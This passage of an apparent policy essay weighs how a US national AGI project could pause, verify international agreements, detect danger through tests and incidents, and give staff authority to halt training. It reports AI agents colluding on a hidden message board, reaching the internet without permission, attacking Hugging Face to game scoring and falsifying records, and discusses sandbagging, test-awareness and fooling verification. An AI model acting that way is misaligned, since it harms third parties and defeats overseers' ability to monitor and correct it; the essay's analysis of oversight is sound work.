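A unilateral pause may also give up less of the American lead than it appears to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, because they learn from American models, published ideas and methods that others have already tested. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have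 less to copy, so the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

A national project would get less of this benefit. If it already kept its models and methods secret, Chinese developers would have lost most of the help from them before the pause began. The project might start the pause with a longer lead, but pausing would do little to slow China further.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the American lead is about eight months and that government measures might extend it to more than two years at best. Its recommendations include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation and better protection for model weights. A commenter on Fist and Khan's article objected that extending the lead seems to contradict the aim of moving resources away from more capable models. The objection applies less to measures that only hold China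 back, but the recommendations also include more electricity and data centres for American AI.

There are also ways to slow down without stopping. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* that a full pause doesn't provide the most time at the most dangerous levels of capability. He proposes limits on the computing power available for AI research, which governments could adjust as AI improved. A single project could slow down gradually by moving its chips to safety research in stages.

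A pause or a gradual slowdown would not be enough if alignment took a decade to solve. Barnett and Scher think some safety problems might need years or decades, and warn that racing leaves time to solve only the easiest ones. If a project with an eight-month lead found such a problem, it would need its rivals to stop as well.

### Building the means to verify an agreement

Barnett and Scher think the project might then shift to making a worldwide halt possible, including through a "verification megaproject". In the earlier example, removing a 25% chance that the halt would collapse lowered the project's limit from 31% to 20%. A project could therefore decide to stop because verification had improved, even if its view of its own AI hadn't changed.

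The Institute for Progress describes several methods for checking what a rival does with its chips.

- Meters could record a data centre's power use. Training a model tends to use more power than running one, and causes large simultaneous peaks.
- Inspectors could repeat a small sample of a data centre's computations to see whether they match what its owner declared. This resembles a tax audit, since the chance of a check can deter cheating.
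- A trusted AI system could examine secret data, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.
- Chips could contain secure mechanisms that report how their owner uses them.

A determined cheat would look for ways around each method, such as making training look like ordinary use or tricking the AI inspector. None of the methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. The report recommends a competition in which teams make mock agreements with one another and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated.

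Some promises would be much easier to check than others. A ban on large training runs might leave clear signs in a data centre's power use. A rule that allows further training only if it improves alignment may be impossible to verify even in principle, because someone would have to judge the purpose of the work. None of these methods can find an undeclared data centre, so intelligence agencies would have to look for it with satellite images, spies and records of chip sales.

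Until the technology improves, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. The report raises the concern that pacing would then amount to pausing. Barnett and Scher would welcome that, but a government that wanted to keep most uses of AI would not.

Verification also conflicts with the secrecy a national project needs. The devices that let a rival check a data centre can give spies, or the AI itself, new ways to attack it. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends separate pilot data centres for verification and for the highest levels of security. Letting inspectors into a project built entirely for secrecy might be slow and risky.

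*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends starting a dedicated verification project before anyone knows whether it will be needed. It also recommends that the AGI project have a body that tracks rivals' progress and prepares for diplomacy, with a plan for what to do if the project discovers an unacceptable risk. If the AGI project waited for that discovery, it might have only a few months to build the verification technology and negotiate.

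### An international halt

Barnett and Scher distinguish the ability to stop from the decision to stop. They call the ability an "Off Switch", which consists of the technology, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could resume without catastrophe, which could take decades.

A national project might make some of this easier. If it already did all American frontier development, the government would have only one developer to stop. It would also have experts who could explain the danger to their counterparts abroad. But it would have to persuade foreign governments that its warning was sincere, after spending years trying to beat them.

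Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, war and locking in a bad political order as high under a national project. Under a halt, they rate the risk of lock-in as medium and the other two as low. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour a halt, though they concede that it would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

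A long halt might also become harder to enforce. According to the Institute for Progress, training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 100 in three years, and inspectors would struggle to find so few. These efficiency gains would slow if the halt also covered research into better algorithms, but that research is harder to monitor than a large data centre.

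China would have to agree to a halt, and its leaders have reasons not to. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed on a line for reporting AI emergencies but not on a slowdown. Amodei's September essay proposed pacing AI development while tightening export controls, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. A halt on those terms would keep China in second place just as it was building power stations faster than the United States.

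So a halt worth 0.8 to the United States might be worth much less to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This complicates the advice to extend the lead before negotiating, because a longer lead gives the United States more time to pause and more to bargain with, but also gives China more reason to see the halt as a trap.

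Amodei thinks a global pause would be hard to verify and is unlikely soon. Diario TI reports that he suggests narrower agreements, such as bans on especially dangerous uses, compulsory tests for biological and cyber risks, and possibly limits on how fast AI may improve itself. These would be easier to negotiate, but only the limits on self-improvement would give a project more time to solve alignment.

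### A joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that several countries could build AGI together. His proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. He presents the proposal as work in progress and supports it only tentatively.

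The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. China could join later. Non-members that did not train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to AI services and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

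MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over its development. But if China refused to join, those training runs could provoke the same fears as an American project would.

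The proposal would give some other countries a say in how much risk to accept, but the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

MacAskill's draft treaty does not list a pause in training among the major decisions, but it does require a two-thirds vote on a policy that links further development to safety measures. That policy could set conditions for stopping training. Without such conditions, the United States could keep training over the objections of every other member. The allies' main protection would then be physical, because half the data centres would be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them.

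## Whether tests and warning signs would reveal the danger in time

The countries in MacAskill's joint project would have kill switches, but they would still need to know when to use them. An American project working alone would have the same problem. Even if its leaders had agreed in advance how much risk was too much, they could not measure that risk directly and would have to estimate it from several kinds of imperfect evidence.

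### Kinds of warning sign

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software or carrying out a research project. A high score proves the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers chose the wrong tasks. The tests also stop being useful once models get almost everything right. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also found that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

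A model that can do harm might never choose to, so developers also test its tendencies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests of whether a model gets round explicit refusals, hides obstacles from its users or takes destructive actions at work. OpenAI also uses AI auditors, which keep changing a situation to provoke bad behaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such tests can prove that a model has a bad tendency but not that it has none, because no developer can try every situation.

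Researchers can find out how much their tests miss by deliberately training a misaligned model and seeing whether colleagues discover what is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos includes such models in its evidence. They are the closest thing researchers have to a known dangerous model for trying out a test. But researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

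Incidents happen outside staged tests, so they leave less doubt about how a model behaves in ordinary use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of cases in which agents clearly violated people's intentions. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst. The number of known incidents partly depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a rising count could mean worse models or better record-keeping.

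Forecasts can give the earliest warning, but they are the easiest evidence to dismiss. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. Naam thinks forecasters expect too much because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. A project could reasonably respond to an alarming forecast by running its next tests sooner, even if it would not stop work.

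Failure on easier problems is a more indirect warning sign. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests watching whether developers can prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. If developers can't solve these problems in today's models, they have less reason to expect success with much more capable ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. That delay is a bad sign for an organisation that may have to notice much subtler faults, though the gap is not evidence about the models' own aims.

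### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a project's leaders think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test catches half of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 100 of those would pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 would pass. So about 12% of the models that passed (100 of 860) would be dangerous.

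If the test caught only a tenth of dangerous models, about 19% of the models that passed would be dangerous (180 of 940), so the leaders would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 3% | 82% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |

Leaders who would stop at 15% would therefore continue after a clean result from the middle test but stop after one from the weakest. They would have to know which test they had, which is hard to establish without models known to be dangerous.

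Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions can catch different models. Five clean results from independent tests, each catching half of dangerous models, would lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 1%. But suppose half of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well, while the tests catch all the others. The first clean result still lowers the chance to 12%, but the next four don't lower it any further. (They raise it slightly, to 14%, because a safe model would by then have had five chances to set off a false alarm.)

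A project can also spoil a test by using it to correct its models. Suppose developers retrain every model that sets off an alarm until it passes. If retraining makes 50 of the 100 dangerous models caught by the middle test safe, but only teaches the other 50 to pass, then all 1,000 models pass and 150 of them are dangerous. Leaders who trusted the original calculation would think a model that passed had a 12% chance of being dangerous, when the chance was 15%.

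### Models that recognise tests

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging) to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

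Some models mention that they may be in a test, but a model that doesn't mention it may still know. Anthropic researchers took their main examples of misbehaviour from transcripts in which the model made no such remark, and still could not rule out that it was aware of the test in some subtler way. Developers have also relied on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less complete record of how they reach decisions.

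OpenAI found in a recent study that models that often reasoned about being in a test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. What a model thinks the test is for may help explain the result, since it might, for example, ignore a warning that it takes for part of a puzzle.

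The same study found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in production. Test scores can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models. But a national project would also need to know whether the safer model is still too dangerous to build on.

OpenAI also warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A project could therefore run the same test on every generation, see the results improve each time and still not know whether the models had become safer or just better at spotting the test.

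### From "it cannot" to "it would not"

A safety case can rest on the claim that a model is unable to do serious harm, or on the claim that it has no tendency to. The first claim is much easier to support. For example, a model that can't manage a long software project can't manage one in secret. But each improvement in capability weakens this claim, and the national project would be trying to make its models as capable as possible.

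Anthropic's reports show the balance shifting. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, used both arguments to conclude that the risk from the company's models was very low. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because the models' abilities were limited. A later Anthropic report still cited limited ability on long software tasks. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

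Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, still begins by arguing that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed. But much of the rest argues that they would not try. The report considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training meant to produce misalignment, the way the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

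None of those grounds is enough by itself, since Anthropic says each makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence if they are independent. Suppose a sceptic initially puts the probability of hidden misalignment at 20%, or odds of one to four, and each ground halves the odds. Four independent grounds would reduce the probability to about 1.5%. If a shared flaw meant that all four together counted as only one, the probability would be 11%. Such a flaw might arise if several generations of models had recognised when they were being tested, because experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests.

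Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions during the company's checks.

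Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

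METR judged that stronger models will undermine the argument that made Anthropic's models look safe in July, and that the argument that would have to replace it was not yet good enough. This is worrying for a project that plans to build much stronger models.

Some of METR's confidence in earlier models came from what happened after their release. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Weeks of public use without a major incident partly reassured METR. Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion that automated research posed little risk, but that evidence since the model's release did.

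A national project that kept its best models secret would lose much of this evidence. Its staff would use the models, but would try far fewer things than millions of customers would. The project could release weaker models and learn from those, but it would have to assume that the stronger ones behaved the same way.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May 2026 AI agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service this way and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

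On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not realise how important the agents' messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

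Agents were back on the internet a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. By then, 55 days had passed since an OpenAI team first saw the message board.

OpenAI's tools and staff had detected problems at least three times before the attack. Each time, people treated the problem as a limited technical one and missed the larger pattern. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. It also says its product safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Many of those safeguards were off because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. A national project would have to run similar tests on its strongest models, so it couldn't rely only on safeguards that it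 switched off for testing.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, examining about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

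Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase still joined in.

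Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators took some time to catch these agents' errors and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently in small trials. A project investigating its own models might face the same difficulty, because both its records and the AI agents it used to read them could be unreliable.

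The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had led to their behaviour, so the incident can be interpreted in very different ways. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still holds that such systems can do terrible damage. The incident is strong evidence that models will cheat together on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they want power for its own sake, because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

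### Incidents that nobody noticed

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during four hacking tests. An outside testing company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts revealed three incidents, which the company announced in July. In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, it discovered a fourth, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic ran it only after preparing transcripts for an outside organisation had shown that the first search was incomplete.

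Companies also have an interest in how people interpret an incident. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to a critic's list reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Officials running a national project would have a similar reason to blame a misconfiguration, because misaligned goals might require them to stop.

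### How often a project would have to test

A warning that takes two months to understand may come early enough while AI improves slowly but far too late during an intelligence explosion. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse compared how much three companies let their models' effective compute grow between rounds of testing. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

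If effective compute grew tenfold a year, these rules would require tests about every four, seven and nine months. If it grew tenfold a month, the intervals would be about nine, 18 and 23 days. Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting of the message board and OpenAI's call to Hugging Face. At the faster rate, effective compute would grow more than sixtyfold in that time, and OpenAI's rule would require about six rounds of tests.

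Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that projects also test at fixed dates and leave a wide margin between the capabilities that staff must report and those that require a halt. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has such a margin, since METR thought the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe even if they had crossed that threshold. But METR did not publish that judgement until November, so the margin must be wide enough to give people time to agree that a model has crossed the reporting threshold.

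### How hard alignment is

People who disagree about how hard alignment is will interpret the same warning sign differently. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic has said making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Barnett and Scher are near the pessimistic end, since they regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If they are right, a project should start with a probability of danger far above 20%, and that probability would stay high even after a reassuring result from a good test.

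Optimists can point out that developers gain experience with each generation of models and that some kinds of misbehaviour have become rarer. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos took careless or unwanted actions less often than any earlier Anthropic model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

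Fewer failures don't necessarily mean less danger, because people give more capable models more important work and supervise them less. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does five times as much harm, the expected harm is two and a half times as great. Anthropic described Mythos as both its best-aligned model and the one whose alignment failures could be most dangerous.

Whether warning signs appear in time also depends on how AI fails. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times. The harder the problems were, the more the models' errors varied from one attempt to the next. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. This would help a project that relied on warning signs, because small accidents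 would probably come before large ones and the AI would not be trying to hide them.

Kinne objects that the method needs problems with known right answers, so it can't show how models behave in open-ended work. The Hugging Face incident is also some evidence against the researchers' prediction, since hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days.

AI can also speed up the search for evidence. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done their investigation in the time available without it. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they help with. A project could check some of this work by having people repeat a sample of it, or by planting known faults to see whether the AI reported them. These checks would take people's time, so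 safety research might not speed up as much as the rest of the project.

The optimists' case would be weaker if a model passed every test and then deceived its developers about something serious in ordinary use. It would also be weaker if an alignment method worked on several generations of models and then failed on a more capable one, or if, as models improved, auditors found fewer and fewer of the faults that researchers had planted in them.

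Pessimists should worry less if auditors kept finding planted faults in stronger models without knowing what to look for, and if test results kept predicting how models behaved after release. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that finding methods that reliably reduce deception or reward hacking even as models grow would be evidence that alignment is relatively easy.

No safe test can give a superintelligence a real chance to take control, so even good results would leave some uncertainty about what it would do with one. But a pessimist who dismisses every good result for this reason has stopped treating tests as evidence, and so has an optimist who blames every incident on a faulty test. Before each new model, the project could ask both to write down what they expect the tests to find and which results would change their minds.

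## Internal checks that could halt the project

Even test results that changed everyone's mind would not stop a national project unless somebody had the authority to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan for giving people that authority. The plan is based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and nobody has tried it. But it borrows heavily from nuclear regulation, aviation, car factories and the intelligence services, whose experience gives some idea of how well its parts might work.

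### One alarm, step by step

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, even a junior engineer can demand an immediate halt to a training run, for example after seeing the model try to break out of its training environment. The engineer calls a designated contact, who stops the run. Senior staff take turns as the contact and keep away from the model while on duty so that it can't manipulate them.

Within the hour, the engineer sends a written justification to two teams. The audit team checks whether the project follows its safety rules and looks for gaps in them. The risk team estimates how likely a catastrophe is. If the threat seems credible, the alarm reaches the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. If nobody below the board resolves the problem, the board decides whether training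 resumes.

Before the project resumes, the technical staff have to present a safety case to the board, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority to accept it. The same rule applies at planned checkpoints, even if nobody has raised an alarm: before pre-training, before the later stages of training, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more data, computing power or other systems. If the staff can't make a convincing case, the project doesn't proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a sound safety case for a much more advanced model, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

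Staff would also have to report to the project's leaders after each regular round of tests, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, and the National Security Agency sent it to all the recipients at once, ahead of less urgent messages. In an AGI project, contractors would be able to write them too.

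A faster channel helps only if someone decides to use it. When a security tool raised an alert at OpenAI in June, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and CRITIC would only have delivered that advice sooner. A list of events that staff must report might have helped more. If the list had included agents reaching the internet without permission, staff would have had to report this in May, whether or not they thought it was serious.

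The project could at least test its procedures before it needs them. The State Department holds CRITIC exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. Barnett and Scher suggest fire drills, war games and simulated whistleblowing. The project could, for example, plant signs of danger in a training run and measure how long someone takes to stop the run.

### False alarms and sabotage

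Other industries let junior staff stop dangerous work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts it, and airlines began training junior crew members to speak up after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. But AI researchers often disagree about what makes a model dangerous, whereas Toyota's workers can probably agree on whether a door is faulty.

A spy could also exploit this authority by repeatedly halting the project in the name of safety. To limit this, Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. If each of 1,000 staff called one needless hour-long halt every two years, the project would lose 500 hours a year, or about 6% of its running time. A spy who called a halt every day would add 365 hours a year, but colleagues would probably notice the pattern within a week or two. The losses would be larger if each run took a long time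 to restart.

Six per cent of a year is about three weeks, which leaders in a close race might refuse to give up. They could instead make staff submit halt requests to the audit or risk team for quick review. That would make sabotage harder, but it might be too slow if a model could do irreversible damage within hours. Hastings-Woodhouse considers such a rapid loss of control speculative but hard to rule out, so thinks the most cautious policy is to let everyone call a halt.

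The design's reliance on one contact is a more serious weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the President order an immediate halt, for example if a rival threatened war over the project. But the data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the President could not use a remote switch and would have to go through the same contact as the engineer. Anyone who wanted training to continue would need only to recruit or mislead that person. The project could reduce this danger at little expense by keeping several contacts on duty, any of whom could stop the run.

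### Dissent and reprisal

Some dangers develop too slowly for an emergency halt, such as a safety team losing its chips to the main training run. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal dissent procedure that requires leaders to resolve disagreements, since many existing procedures only ensure that leaders hear about them. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for employees and contractors. A three-person panel reviews the dissenter's case, ideally with technical experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter can appeal against the decision.

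The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for handling staff dissent is far too slow for an intelligence explosion. *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets a goal of 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, nearly ten months in total. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. The commission can act sooner on an immediate safety problem, but an AGI project would need to settle even ordinary technical disputes in days.

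Employees also have to be willing to use the procedure. According to an audit by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General, reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that staff feared reprisals. A later study by the commission, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that the share of employees who believed they could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015.

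About 15% of employees in the 2015 survey still said they would not use the formal procedures, and 82% of those, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The study did not find conclusive evidence that reprisals were widespread. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) uses a leaked page to argue that the problem was worse than the commission admitted. Everyone on that page who had filed a formal dissent and answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledges that this might have been only one person.

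A secret project would probably restrict what each employee knew, so perhaps only three people would see a particular fault. If hundreds could see it, one in eight staying silent might not matter. If each of the three had a one-in-eight chance of staying silent, independently of the others, the chance that all three did so would be only about 0.2%. If the same manager intimidated all three, that chance could be close to one in eight.

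Potential whistleblowers in an AGI project have only uncertain legal protection. The law protects employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who saw a 5% chance that the next model would escape human control might struggle to prove the danger was specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also unclear whether existing law protects people who use an official dissent procedure.

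The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help staff raise concerns. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee says that AI companies' alleged use of nondisclosure agreements discourages current and former employees from speaking. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) explains that the act would let employees and contractors take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June.

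The second bill, printed in the Congressional Record, covers reprisals that a federal employee orders against a contractor's employee. This would matter in the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects, where companies might employ the researchers while officials directed the work. The Senate passed the bill in April 2026, and it then went to the House (Congress Docket, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, 2025).

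Secrecy would remain a problem under either bill, because few outsiders could lawfully see the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one for Afghanistan's reconstruction, with enough technical expertise to audit the project. Federal inspectors general can subpoena documents and take whistleblowers' complaints. If the project came under the Defense Department, its inspector general's reports would go to Congress, and the public would get redacted versions. Independent AI researchers with security clearances could also review the project. Anthropic discovered its fourth hacking incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. But if the project recruited most of the country's AI researchers, few would remain independent enough to review it.

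### A board the President can dismiss

The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would be led by civilians and consist of experts on catastrophic AI risk. An act of Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid training at a new scale and specific uses of new models in research. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. But the safety board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must respond to but may reject.

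Vacancies have recently weakened that board without anyone having to overrule it. Congress's auditors report in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (GAO 2025) that it fell to two members in January 2025, losing its quorum for the second time in two years. They warned that with only one member it could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty 2025) reports that Patricia Lee was the only member from October. The following April, she was still writing to the Energy Department with advice on maintaining safety oversight during government shutdowns, in *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (Lee 2026).

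A president can now probably remove members of such boards as well. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom President Trump had dismissed over a disagreement about priorities. The majority held that the President must be able to remove at will any official who exercises executive power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the ruling exposes the heads of most independent regulatory agencies to dismissal.

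The justices did not define the limits of executive power, so the ruling might not cover a purely advisory board. But Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposed the AGI board before the ruling, wanted its decisions to be binding, which probably makes its members easier to dismiss. Under the proposal, the President could stop training but could not restart it without the board, though a president who wanted to restart it could remove the members who refused.

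Congress still has some ways to protect the board's decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority, and that the Senate can refuse to confirm new members. Whether these rules restrain the project depends on what happens when the board can't act. Emptying the board would stop the project if it needs the board's approval to continue, but not if it can continue until the board objects, because the board could no longer object.

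Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints require the board's approval, so an empty board would block the next stage. Under the emergency procedure, longer halts need more senior approval, which suggests that training resumes if nobody grants it. But resuming also requires the board to accept a safety case. Congress would have to decide which rule prevails when the board is deadlocked or has no quorum.

It also matters whether a supermajority is defined as a fixed number of votes or a share of sitting members. Suppose three of the five members belong to the President's party and resuming training takes four votes. If the President dismisses the other two, the remaining three can't resume training until the Senate confirms a replacement. If the law instead requires two thirds of sitting members, those three can resume it immediately. Requiring a fixed number of votes is therefore safer, although the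 Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

### What the board would know

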